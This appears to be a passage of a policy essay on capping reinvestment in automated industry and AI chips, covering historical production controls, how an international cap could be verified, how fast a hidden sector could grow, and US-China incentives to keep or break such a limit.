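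The plan worked well enough that contractors could usually count on getting their metal, and munitions output rose by well over half in 1943. The plan deserves only part of the credit, because metal production was also growing and the rush to build new war plants was ending. Shortages then appeared in parts the plan didn't cover, such as valves and bearings, and the board had to schedule those separately. The government was also buying much of what the factories made, an advantage that a regulator of automated industry might lack.

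From 1939, Britain also required companies to get the Treasury's consent before raising more than a modest sum by selling shares or bonds, and a Capital Issues Committee advised on which projects served the national interest. The control lasted in some form until 1959, but it didn't stop companies from investing their own profits, which paid for most of British industry's investment after the war. A similar control would do even less to limit automated firms that could finance nearly all their own growth.

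Building licences also restricted those companies, because the rules applied no matter who paid. From 1940 to 1954, anyone in Britain who wanted to build above a low cost limit needed a licence. But by 1947 officials had approved more construction than the available timber, steel and labour could complete, so unfinished houses piled up and the government had to cut new projects. The United States had a similar rule during the war, and private construction there fell by about two-thirds between 1941 and 1943, although shortages would have reduced it anyway.

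Controls that let officials decide which firms benefited also encouraged corruption. In January 1949 a British inquiry reported that a junior trade minister had accepted gifts from businessmen seeking favours from his department. Permits to run robots could be worth far more than the favours those businessmen sought, which is a strong reason to auction the permits rather than let officials allocate them.

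## Could an international cap be verified?

A government that caps production at home can search any factory it suspects. Under an international cap, it also has to know what its rivals are building where it has no police. Inspectors could probably check a cap on chips fairly well with existing methods, if governments let them in. A cap on factories, mines and robots would be harder to check, because these look the same whether or not they break the rules. Under either cap, a small undeclared sector could grow large if nobody found it within a few years.

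### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing all new equipment under monitoring, and finding undeclared equipment. They write about agreements that limit AI through its chips, but any cap on equipment would involve the same tasks.

They think inspectors could control monitored data centres, because at worst they could switch off any whose work they couldn't check. New chips also look manageable because few plants can make them, so governments could halt production if tracking failed. Finding hidden capacity is the first task to fail, because as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, the buildings that could house them become smaller and more numerous.

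This could happen quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four.

Tracking new chips makes the search for hidden ones easier. If every new chip goes straight into a monitored building, inspectors only have to find the chips that existed when the agreement began. Yet the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed focus more on monitored facilities than on new or hidden chips.

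### A draft agreement for tracking chips

Scher and colleagues drafted the full text of a possible treaty, which shows what tracking chips would involve. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of these chips' locations, types and numbers, with serial numbers where possible, and would then update it at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving them. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

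Monitoring of new chips would start when memory and logic dies are made and continue through packaging, sale and installation. A plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's Executive Council could also cap yearly chip production at a level that replaced ageing chips and allowed modest expansion. This limit comes close to a cap on reinvestment, though its purpose is to stop countries from stockpiling chips before leaving the treaty.

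Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it couldn't simply sign an international agreement on a cap, because China doesn't accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in Taiwan's nuclear facilities, which international inspectors already visit under an agreement that includes the United States.

Inspectors would use cameras in each data centre, measure its power use and network traffic, and rerun some of its declared work to see whether the results matched. They would also need to know who was using the chips, since a customer in another country can rent them remotely. The United States issued rules restricting such remote access in November 2026, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports.

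Governments would look for the largest undeclared clusters first. They would aim to start monitoring all those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The table gives the draft's ratings of how well each method would help one country check another.

| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
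| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Little use |
| Electricity records | Very useful | Little use | Little use |
| Chip sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Interviews with staff and suppliers | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |

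Sales records still help with small clusters because they track chips rather than buildings. Inspections help only once someone suspects a particular site. Whistleblowers matter most when a government itself is breaking the rules, since even a secret state project needs many engineers and technicians. The draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and void any contract that required their silence.

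A country could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

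### How many chips could go unnoticed?

Using public sources, Epoch AI located facilities holding about 15% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. It looked only for large sites, so a government with legal powers and spies would surely find many more. Epoch AI also identified the companies that own 15.7 million of the chips, though knowing a chip's owner doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Smuggling could explain some of these. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

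Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for around 10,000 H100-equivalents. These sites have large cooling plants that few other buildings of their size need. The cooling equipment of a 1-megawatt data centre looks like that of a hotel or hospital, and a 0.1-megawatt data centre fits in a shipping container. The number of candidates also rises as the size threshold falls, from between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide to between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

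The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but they would be looking for sites that were deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

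Such gaps matter less for a cap on growth than for a ban on training dangerous models. A single hidden site with 10,000 chips might be enough to train a prohibited model. The same chips could replace fewer than 90,000 workers, on the central estimate of how much computing it takes to replace one. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post, proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of data centres they add, and argues that even such a coarse agreement would cause a significant delay. If the limit were 20 gigawatts a year, one undeclared 10-megawatt site would exceed it by 0.05%.

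### Would inspectors need new technology?

Some proposals rely on chips that could report their own location or prove what work they had done without revealing trade secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments needn't wait for these. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's AI companies, with permission to read messages, code and computing logs. To check for hidden projects, they could compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing that companies had declared, and also examine satellite images and electricity data.

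The obvious objection is that neither country would reveal so much to its main rival. AI Frontiers replies that AI companies guard their secrets so poorly that both governments could steal most of them anyway. That argument is fair for commercial laboratories but less convincing for military data centres. Comparing records works only for suppliers that cooperate, and it shows how many chips are missing but not where they are.

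Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more cautious in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They find that most of the methods they reviewed need years of development, but that physical access can often replace them. They also recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because many small data centres may soon be able to train a model together. Barnett and colleagues likewise rate shipment tracking and data-centre inspections as ready to use, while hardware that tracks a chip's location has no working prototype. An agreement that began soon would therefore have to rely on intrusive inspections, and could relax them as the technology improved.

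Governments have done little of the preparation. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and other researchers published in November 2026, covers the possibilities and limits of such cooperation. That month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither government explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

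### From chips to factories

Robot plants, mines, steel mills and power stations are much easier to find than a room full of chips. But they are all lawful and common, so finding one doesn't prove a violation. Inspectors would have to judge what each site was for and how much it produced.

Data centres already present a mild version of this problem. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also draw steady power, so a load of 10 megawatts doesn't identify a data centre. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that none has been converted into a data centre. An inspector could tell by walking in, but an inspector in a machinery plant would still have to find out whether the machines being made there were going to harvest wheat or build more machinery plants.

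Nuclear inspectors monitor just over 700 facilities worldwide, whereas the United States alone has more than 250,000 manufacturing plants. An agreement would therefore have to concentrate on the largest plants and a few products, such as robots, machine tools and power equipment.

Counting the machines that leave a factory may work better than inspecting how they are made. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of each other's former missile plants for thirteen years. They could weigh the vehicles that came out, and X-ray some of them, without entering the plant. Inspectors could count a robot plant's output in much the same way and learn little about its technology. They would have to check many more shipments, because robots are smaller than missiles and many other machines can do a robot's work.

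Such counts could verify a cap on quantity but not a cap on share, because the share also depends on the value of everything a country produces. A government that overstated its output by a quarter could reinvest a quarter more and still appear to comply. Under an 8.7% cap, with a maximum growth rate of 0.8 a year, its real output would double in eight years instead of ten.

Foreign intelligence would be a poor check on a country's claims about what share of its output it reinvests. During the Cold War, the United States could count Soviet missile silos fairly accurately by satellite. But in the 1980s the CIA put Soviet output at about half of America's, when some Soviet economists thought it was a third or less. An international agreement would therefore do better to cap quantities of equipment. Governments that wanted to cap the share reinvested could do so at home, where they can at least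 demand company accounts.

### How fast could a hidden sector catch up?

Suppose a cap holds the declared economy to a growth rate of 0.07 a year, so that it doubles every ten years. A hidden sector 1% as large ignores the cap, reinvests everything and grows at 0.8. Its size relative to the declared economy grows at the difference between the two rates, so

time to overtake = ln(100) ÷ (0.8 − 0.07) = 6.3 years

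If inspectors found nine-tenths of the hidden sector at the start, the rest would overtake the declared economy only about three years later. A tighter cap also lets the hidden sector overtake sooner. If the declared economy were allowed to grow at 0.4, the hidden sector would take eleven and a half years to pass it.

The hidden sector would become easier to detect as it grew. If the declared economy has 100 units of equipment and the hidden sector has 1, the declared economy adds 7 units in the first year and the hidden sector adds about 0.8, or about a tenth of the total expansion. After three years the hidden sector would be adding more equipment each year than the whole declared economy. Inspectors should therefore look for unexplained construction before unexplained output. Even at the start, a hidden sector equal to 1% of today's American economy would use around 40 terawatt-hours of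 electricity a year, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. It could probably pass for ordinary industry only with a government's help.

The six-year figure assumes that the hidden sector can get all the chips and materials it needs. Suppose instead that inspectors track every new chip, so the sector has only the million or so chips that are unaccounted for today. If the declared economy has the equivalent of 160 million automated workers, the hidden sector starts with 1.6 million. On the central estimate, a million H100-equivalents can run nearly 9 million workers. The sector would grow at full speed for about two years, reaching roughly 5% of the declared economy's size, and then run short of computing. After that, its growth would depend on how fast software reduced the computing that each worker needed.

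| Hidden sector's access to computing | Time to overtake the declared economy |
|---|---|
| As many chips as it wants | 6 years |
| A million chips, and the computing needed per worker halves every year | 7 years |
| A million chips, and the computing needed per worker halves every two years | 13 years |
| A million chips, and no improvement in software | Never |

Chip tracking is thus a strong defence if software improves slowly, but a weak one if it improves quickly. The calculation leaves out wear, which would help the inspectors because the hidden sector couldn't replace worn-out chips. The result also depends on how much computing each worker needs, which is very uncertain. If a worker needs 100 times less, a million chips are enough for the sector to overtake even if software doesn't improve. If a worker needs 100 times more, a million chips could run fewer than 90,000 workers, too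 few for the sector to start at 1%.

The need for materials and parts would also slow a hidden sector. To grow at 0.8 on its own, it would need a small version of every industry that supplies its machines, from mining to bearings. It could buy whatever it couldn't make, but its suppliers would have records of the sales. A regulator could look for records of sales of specialised machine tools, precision gears and chip-making equipment, which have few sellers.

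### What nuclear accounting suggests

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long faced a similar problem in checking whether a country with a lawful nuclear industry is diverting a little of its material to weapons. It uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, but its basic method is bookkeeping. A plant declares its opening stock, adds what it receives and subtracts what it ships. Inspectors compare the result with what they measure at the end of the period.

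The two figures rarely match exactly, because nobody can perfectly measure powders, liquids and residue in pipes. The IAEA therefore asks whether the gap could hide a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a country would need for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The agency also sets itself a deadline for detecting missing material, based on how quickly a country could turn it into a weapon. The deadline is about one month for separated plutonium and three months for plutonium in spent fuel.

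At a large plant, even a small percentage error in measuring material can exceed a significant quantity. In 2003 Japan reported that the accounts of its Tokai reprocessing plant were short by 206 kilograms of plutonium. That was about 3% of what the plant had separated over 25 years, but enough for about 25 bombs. Officials later attributed most of the gap to waste, radioactive decay and earlier overestimates.

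Chips should be easier to account for, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Suppose a country starts a quarter with 5 million H100-equivalents, receives 600,000, exports 100,000 and destroys 50,000 under supervision. Inspectors should find 5.45 million at the end of the quarter. If they find 5.4 million, the missing 50,000 could replace about 440,000 workers, and inspectors could ask about each missing chip by its serial number. Robots could have serial numbers as well. Steel, copper and fuel are harder to account for because, like plutonium in solution, they have to be measured in bulk. The world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year, so a 1% error would be 19 million tonnes, nearly twice what France produces.

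A cap on automated production would need its own significant quantity. One way to set it is to decide how large a hidden sector governments could tolerate, then work backwards from how long they would need to find and shut it down. The table assumes that governments want to stop the hidden sector before it reaches 10% of a declared economy growing at 0.07 a year.

| Time needed to find the sector and shut it down | Largest tolerable starting size if it grows at 0.8 | If it grows at 1.6 |
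|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| 2 years | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 4 years | 0.5% | 0.02% |

With a year to detect the sector and a year to stop it, the significant quantity would be about 2% of declared capacity. In an economy with 160 million automated workers, that is 3.7 million workers, who would need about 420,000 H100-equivalents. A million chips are now unaccounted for, so governments would have to trace over half of them to meet this standard.

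| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Automated production |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Kilograms of plutonium and uranium | H100-equivalents | Robots, megawatts, machinery plants |
| Significant quantity | 8 kg of plutonium | About 400,000 | About 2% of declared capacity |
| Discrepancy to expect | About 1% where plants separate plutonium | Close to zero for registered chips | Perhaps several per cent for bulk materials |
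| Time allowed for detection | One month for separated plutonium | One year | One year |

The figures for chips and automated production are illustrative and would shrink as technology improved. Eight kilograms of plutonium makes about one bomb however fast the economy grows, but a hidden sector that could grow at 1.6 would be dangerous at about a fifth of the size. Inspectors would also need frequent counts. The 90-day updates in the draft by Scher and colleagues seem about right, since a sector growing at 0.8 expands by about 22% in that time.

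A hidden sector could also keep growing after inspectors detect it. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium declarations didn't match their own measurements. North Korea refused their request for a special inspection in 1993 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A hidden sector growing at 0.8 a year would double 15 times in the thirteen years between the refusal and the test.

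## Who would gain or lose from a limit, and would they keep to it?

North Korea's government accepted decades of sanctions because it thought having a nuclear bomb was worth it. A government deciding whether to break a cap on automated production would also weigh the penalties against the gain, and the gain would be unusually large because growth compounds.

### Why breaking a limit pays

In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two countries each start with 100 units of equipment and a maximum growth rate of 0.8 a year. One reinvests all its output and the other reinvests half. After two years the first has 495 units and the second has 223, so the first can produce a little over twice as much. After five years it can produce more than seven times as much.

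The first country's sacrifice is short. Over the two years, people in the second country consume 123 units from their automated industry. People in the first consume nothing from theirs, though they can still live on what the ordinary economy makes. If the first country then starts consuming half its output too, its people catch up in total consumption within eleven months. After that, they consume more than twice as much each year as people in the second country.

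The lead also lasts after the cheating stops. Suppose both countries agree to hold growth to 0.07 a year, and one reinvests everything for a year before the other finds out and does the same. The cheat is then about twice as large as the other country, and stays so for as long as the two grow at the same rate. The other country is only eleven months behind. In an economy growing at 2.5% a year, that delay would leave a gap of only about 2%.

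A Forethought podcast raises the possibility that having twice a rival's GDP could bring a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. That is speculative, but twice as many factories would be a serious military advantage even with equal technology.

Trade might shrink the leading country's advantage. In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one participant argued that companies in the leading country could earn far more in the short run by producing and selling their technology abroad, which would help other countries grow. Another agreed that they would sell it but doubted that foreign firms could copy the products nearly as fast as the leader improved them. A government that wanted to stay ahead could also forbid the sales.

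The gains from cheating are much smaller at the beginning, when shortages of machine tools and builders still limit growth regardless of the reinvestment rate. An agreement would therefore be easiest to keep in its first few years, and governments could use that time to build up inspections.

### Would some country always say yes?

Binder argues that restraint is unstable even if the largest powers want it. If the United States banned the robots and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. If both banned them, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing robots and AI. The temptation would never fade, and Binder concludes that "someone would say yes." Even a small state with automated industry could field more firepower than a much more populous state without it.

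The argument is strong if many countries could break the limit independently. Suppose 20 countries could start an industrial explosion, and each has only a 5% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that none of them has started one is 36% after one year and less than 1% after five.

But a country needs more than permission to start one. If a country with a twentieth of the capped countries' industry grew at 0.8 while they grew at 0.07, it would catch up in about four years. It would need chips, machine tools and precision parts, and today it would have to buy most of them from companies in a few countries. If those countries belonged to the agreement and refused to sell, the number of countries that could break it would fall from 20 to perhaps two or three. Binder's argument would gradually become stronger again as more countries learned to make the parts themselves or as software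 improved enough to run robots on simpler chips.

### The choice as a game

When only two countries matter, the choice resembles a standard problem in game theory. The table shows what each outcome might be worth to one government, in arbitrary points. If both countries race, each gets 4 points, which takes into account the risk that one of them loses control of its AI.

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival breaks the limit |
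|---|---|---|
| **Keep the limit** | 10 | 0 |
| **Break the limit** | 15 | 4 |

Whatever the rival does, this government gets more by breaking the limit. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 4, though both would prefer the 10 they would each get if both kept to the limit. The blog post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) also uses game theory to explain why slowing down alone doesn't work. In the table, a country that slows down alone gets nothing.

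The 15 points depend on two assumptions. The first is that a rival takes a year to notice and respond, which gives the cheat a lead of about 108%. The second is that each 10% of lead adds one point to the 4 for racing.

| What changes | Value of breaking the limit alone | Value if both keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the rival responds after a year | 15 | 10 |
| The rival responds after three months | 6 | 10 |
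| Other countries withhold parts, which halves the cheat's growth to 0.4 | 8 | 10 |
| The cheat sees an extra 40% chance of losing control of its AI, an outcome worth nothing | 9 | 10 |
| Countries that keep the limit share technology worth 6 points to each | 15 | 16 |

Cheating would break even if rivals took about eight months to respond. If better technology raised the maximum growth rate to 1.6, this time would fall below four months. A looser limit would be easier to keep. If countries could reinvest half their output and the maximum growth rate were 0.8, a cheat would gain more slowly, giving its rivals 14 months to respond. The tightest cap may therefore not slow growth the most, because governments are more likely to break it.

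Even with these changes, a government that expects its rival to break the limit does better by racing. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one in which both countries keep the limit and one in which neither does. Fear of losing control of AI is an especially fragile reason to comply. An uncontrollable AI built abroad could be as dangerous as one built at home, so each government would comply out of fear only if it believed the other was afraid too.

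Real governments don't have scores like these, and leaders may care more about prestige or staying in office than about output. A country that thinks it will lose a race also has more reason to want a limit than one that expects to win. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, law professor Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten China with throttling, and to give up that threat in exchange for a mutual deal on pacing. Such a threat could leave China worse off if it refuses a deal, but it doesn't make second place more acceptable.

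### Can the United States afford to slow down?

The most detailed argument that a country could adopt a limit without losing its lead concerns AI research. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) considers a policy in which the United States limits the compute that its laboratories use for research while they continue to deploy AI. Parrack argues that the United States could do this and keep its advantage over China, because that advantage comes mainly from a multiyear lead in computing capacity rather than from its research lead of only a few months.

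Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. Other estimates are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of total capacity and China 12%, which is between six and seven times as much. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts the ratio at roughly seven, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten.

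More compute speeds up research, though less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and might do research 1.9 times as fast. This is close to a square-root rule, in which four times the compute doubles the speed. The United States could therefore match China's research pace with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

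The United States could also run far more AI workers than China. If China spent half of its one unit of compute on research and the United States spent the same amount out of its nine, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other work, 17 times China's 0.5. This assumes that a single laboratory does all the American research. If four American companies each spent as much on research as all of China, the ratio would still be 14.

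Parrack adds that slowing down might cause little overall delay. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these. A slower pace would also give laboratories time to protect themselves against spies. Without that protection, Parrack argues, the American lead is largely an illusion.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by the think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute in one laboratory. It judges that China has enough chips to match training runs of about 100,000 processors, but expects frontier models to need millions of processors by 2030. Parrack's own figures partly address this concern. If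 the largest American laboratory had a quarter of the country's compute, it would still have more than twice as much as all of China, and the square-root rule implies that it could do research about one and a half times as fast.

Export controls might also fail while the United States was slowing down. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow China, only partly because of smuggling. A ninefold lead leaves room for some smuggling, and by the estimates given earlier, smugglers have taken at most about a million H100s into China, a small part of the American stock. A Chinese chip industry that no longer needed foreign suppliers would weaken the argument more.

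The third possibility is that the United States slows too much and accidentally lets China pull ahead. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, point out that the present gap doesn't show how much slowing is too much, because some of China's progress comes from America. Chinese developers use smuggled chips and train models on the output of American ones, a method called distillation. Lifland and colleagues infer that slowing American research would slow China too, since there would be less to copy. The size of this effect depends on how much progress Chinese developers could make without American models, which is hard to observe until America slows down.

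Parrack's case seems sound for a modest and reversible slowdown in research, but it is weaker as a basis for an agreement. Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it has defended its lead in compute. But if Salib is right, that lead also gives China a reason to refuse any deal that would make the lead permanent.

### Does the argument carry over to factories?

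Parrack's argument that the United States can accept slower research doesn't support a cap on reinvestment. The argument relies on the country remaining free to put many more AI workers into its economy and armed forces, and a limit on building robots, factories and power stations would restrict that deployment.

China also leads in most of what an industrial explosion requires. The robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics, and the first row uses Parrack's ratio.

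| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute, relative to China | about 9 | 1 |
| Electricity generated in 2024 | about 4,400 terawatt-hours | about 10,000 terawatt-hours |
| Steel made in 2024 | about 80 million tonnes | about 1 billion tonnes |
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | 34,000 | 295,000 |

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why so many discussions of the AI race treat model capability as decisive and neglect manufacturing, energy, minerals and engineering talent. A common answer is that compute matters most. In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith acknowledged China's engineers, energy and ability to mobilise resources but still called compute the likely deciding factor.

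Whether Feith is right about factories depends on how much computing an automated worker needs. Companies had probably sold 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. With about a tenth of them, China could run around 45 million automated workers, using the central estimate of computing per worker. That is enough for the first few years of an industrial explosion, when the robot population in *The AI Industrial Explosion* grows from near zero to tens of millions. In that case, America's extra chips would do little for its factories, which would be short of steel, machine tools and electricity. If a worker needed 100 times more computing, China could run only about half a million, and America's lead in chips would be decisive.

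If a cap let every country grow at the same rate, the ratios between them would stay as they were when it began. The United States would keep its lead in compute, and China would keep its lead in industry. If an agreement capped only chips, China would have to accept being permanently behind in computing, and if it capped only factories, the United States would have to accept the same in manufacturing. Capping both may be the most promising basis for a deal, because each country would keep the lead it has. But America's lead would be less secure, because China is already learning to make better chips, while American industry could catch up in robots only by building very fast, which the cap would prevent.

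### Do authoritarian states have an advantage?

Forethought's conversation also discusses whether authoritarian governments have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a government could lose the race to build human-level AI but still become the dominant industrial power. Both are plausible, because such a government can hold down consumption, build a power station over local objections and direct banks to finance it. China has recently invested about 40% of its GDP, roughly twice the American share. Wang calls China an "engineering state" and the United States a "lawyerly society", a difference that would matter more for factories than for software.

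High investment doesn't guarantee fast growth. The Soviet Union put a very large share of its output into new capital in the 1970s and 1980s, but its growth became very slow, partly because planners kept financing poor projects. AI might improve planning. One listener to the podcast expected it to take over much of the calculation that markets do, but thought it would struggle to learn what people want. That matters less in an economy that mostly makes machines for its own factories, because a steel mill's needs are easier to calculate than a family's.

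Democracies can also reinvest heavily when their voters feel threatened. The United States devoted about two-fifths of its output to war at the peak of the Second World War. Authoritarian states' advantage would probably be largest in peacetime, when voters in democracies have no obvious reason to give up consumption.

An authoritarian government could more easily order its companies to comply with a limit, but it could also order them to cheat, and a whistleblower there would take a much greater risk than in a democracy. A democratic government would find cheating harder to hide, but voters could replace it with one that had promised to leave the agreement.

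### Winners and losers at home

AI companies have themselves asked for slower development. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading companies called on the US government to prepare for pacing automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. In November Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that a 14-day version already operates inside Anthropic.

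Critics suspect a commercial motive. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares when the first essay appeared.

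If companies supported a limit for commercial reasons, that would affect how the limit was written, but it wouldn't show that the limit was a bad idea. A cap that gave existing owners free permits would protect them from newcomers, so they might well support it. If the government auctioned the permits, existing owners would have to pay for that protection. Asking companies whether they would accept an auction is therefore a fair test of why they want a limit.

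The leading companies' proposals also concern research. A cap on equipment would hurt these companies differently, because they have promised to buy huge amounts of computing, about $895 billion worth in Anthropic's case, and would still owe much of the money if they couldn't use what they had ordered. Among their creditors, lenders to half-built data centres could lose heavily, while those with claims on finished ones might do better, because scarce computing rents for more.

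Chip suppliers could gain as well. Suppose a company sells 10 million chips a year at $30,000 each, and each costs $10,000 to make, so it earns $200 billion. If a cap cut sales to 7 million and the price rose to $45,000, it would earn $245 billion. Japanese carmakers also earned more on each car under the export limit of 1981. But the companies that make chip-making equipment, turbines and transformers depend on their customers' expansion, so they would lose orders without higher prices to make up for it. They would probably be among the limit's most determined opponents.

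Workers' interests would change over time. Binder expects the early boom to draw more people into factories, since investors would be competing for builders and machinery before there were many robots. The boom would also raise the prices of physical goods for a while. A limit during this period would mean fewer well-paid jobs for construction and factory workers, but smaller price rises for everyone else. Later, when robots could do the same work, a limit would protect many of those jobs. A trade union might therefore oppose a limit at first and demand one five years later, when automated industry would be harder to restrain.

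Residents who oppose data centres near their homes are likely to support a limit, but a majority that depends on them would be unreliable, because many would be satisfied if the data centre were built somewhere else.

Governments that sold permits would have a financial stake in the limit. In the earlier example of a robot market, a million permits sell for $200,000 each, and the price falls by $100,000 for each further million issued. Selling a million raises $200 billion, but selling 1.5 million at $150,000 raises $225 billion. A finance ministry would therefore want to sell 50% more permits than the regulator intended. An independent body setting the cap could resist this pressure, at least for a time.

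Permit revenue could also make governments less accountable to their citizens. Binder compares full automation to oil wealth, which already lets some governments ignore people they don't need to tax. Paying the money out as a dividend, as in AI Futures Project's scenario, would reduce that danger and give voters a reason to defend the permit system. But voters too might prefer whatever number of permits raised the most money, even if that meant a looser cap.

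### Which designs attract support?

Slowing AI is popular in the United States. In an October 2026 Associated Press-NORC poll quoted by josefely, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. Majorities of every party chose "too fast". But the pollsters asked about AI development, not robot factories, and people who want AI to develop more slowly might still want robot factories to grow if that made houses cheaper.

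People who want a slowdown have different reasons, including electricity use, lost jobs, inequality and cyberattacks. A power cap would address electricity use, a tax on layoffs would address lost jobs, and limits on software would address cyberattacks. A reinvestment cap might help with jobs and electricity use, but only indirectly, so few people would choose it first.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in Transformer, judged that AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local contests, but that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. It also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though a bill would still need President Trump's signature.

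Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that support for slowing AI will remain confused until people say which method they mean. He distinguishes three methods. Input limits reduce the compute or other resources that go into development, safety gates require developers to pass a standard before continuing, and speed limits cap progress over a given time. He recommends preparing all three and using them in sequence.

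These designs can appeal to people who otherwise disagree. Someone could oppose nearly all safety requirements and still accept a slower pace because it would give society time to adapt without further rules. Leicht suggests that even people who want fast progress might support pacing as insurance against a harsher response. If AI advances so quickly that politicians panic, they may shut down a laboratory or put the whole industry under national-security control.

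Input limits have another attraction for companies, which can use the compute taken from research to serve paying customers. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might shift some of its compute this way, and that Sacks has made a similar argument for spending more compute on products. But Leicht thinks such limits are fairly easy to game.

The coalition for pacing AI research would probably break up over a cap on reinvestment. Pacing moves compute from research to customers, so a company can still sell more, whereas a cap on new chips, power stations and robots limits what it can sell. Enthusiasts who see pacing as a way to keep products coming would have little reason to support the cap. Support would have to come from people worried about jobs, rivals' armies or concentrated power, perhaps joined by incumbents hoping for free permits.

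Leicht also thinks the "but China" objection no longer persuades American politicians to leave AI alone, because the American lead is large and the dangers have become more visible. But his prediction is about AI research, and the United States has no such lead in manufacturing, so the objection would have more force there.

### When would a limit hold?

Rivals have kept to limits on military production before. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to hold their battleship fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3. The agreement lasted more than a decade, partly because a battleship took years to build in a dockyard that foreigners could watch. All three navies put more money into large cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't limit. Japan came to resent its lower ratio, gave notice in 1934 and was free of the limits by the end of 1936.

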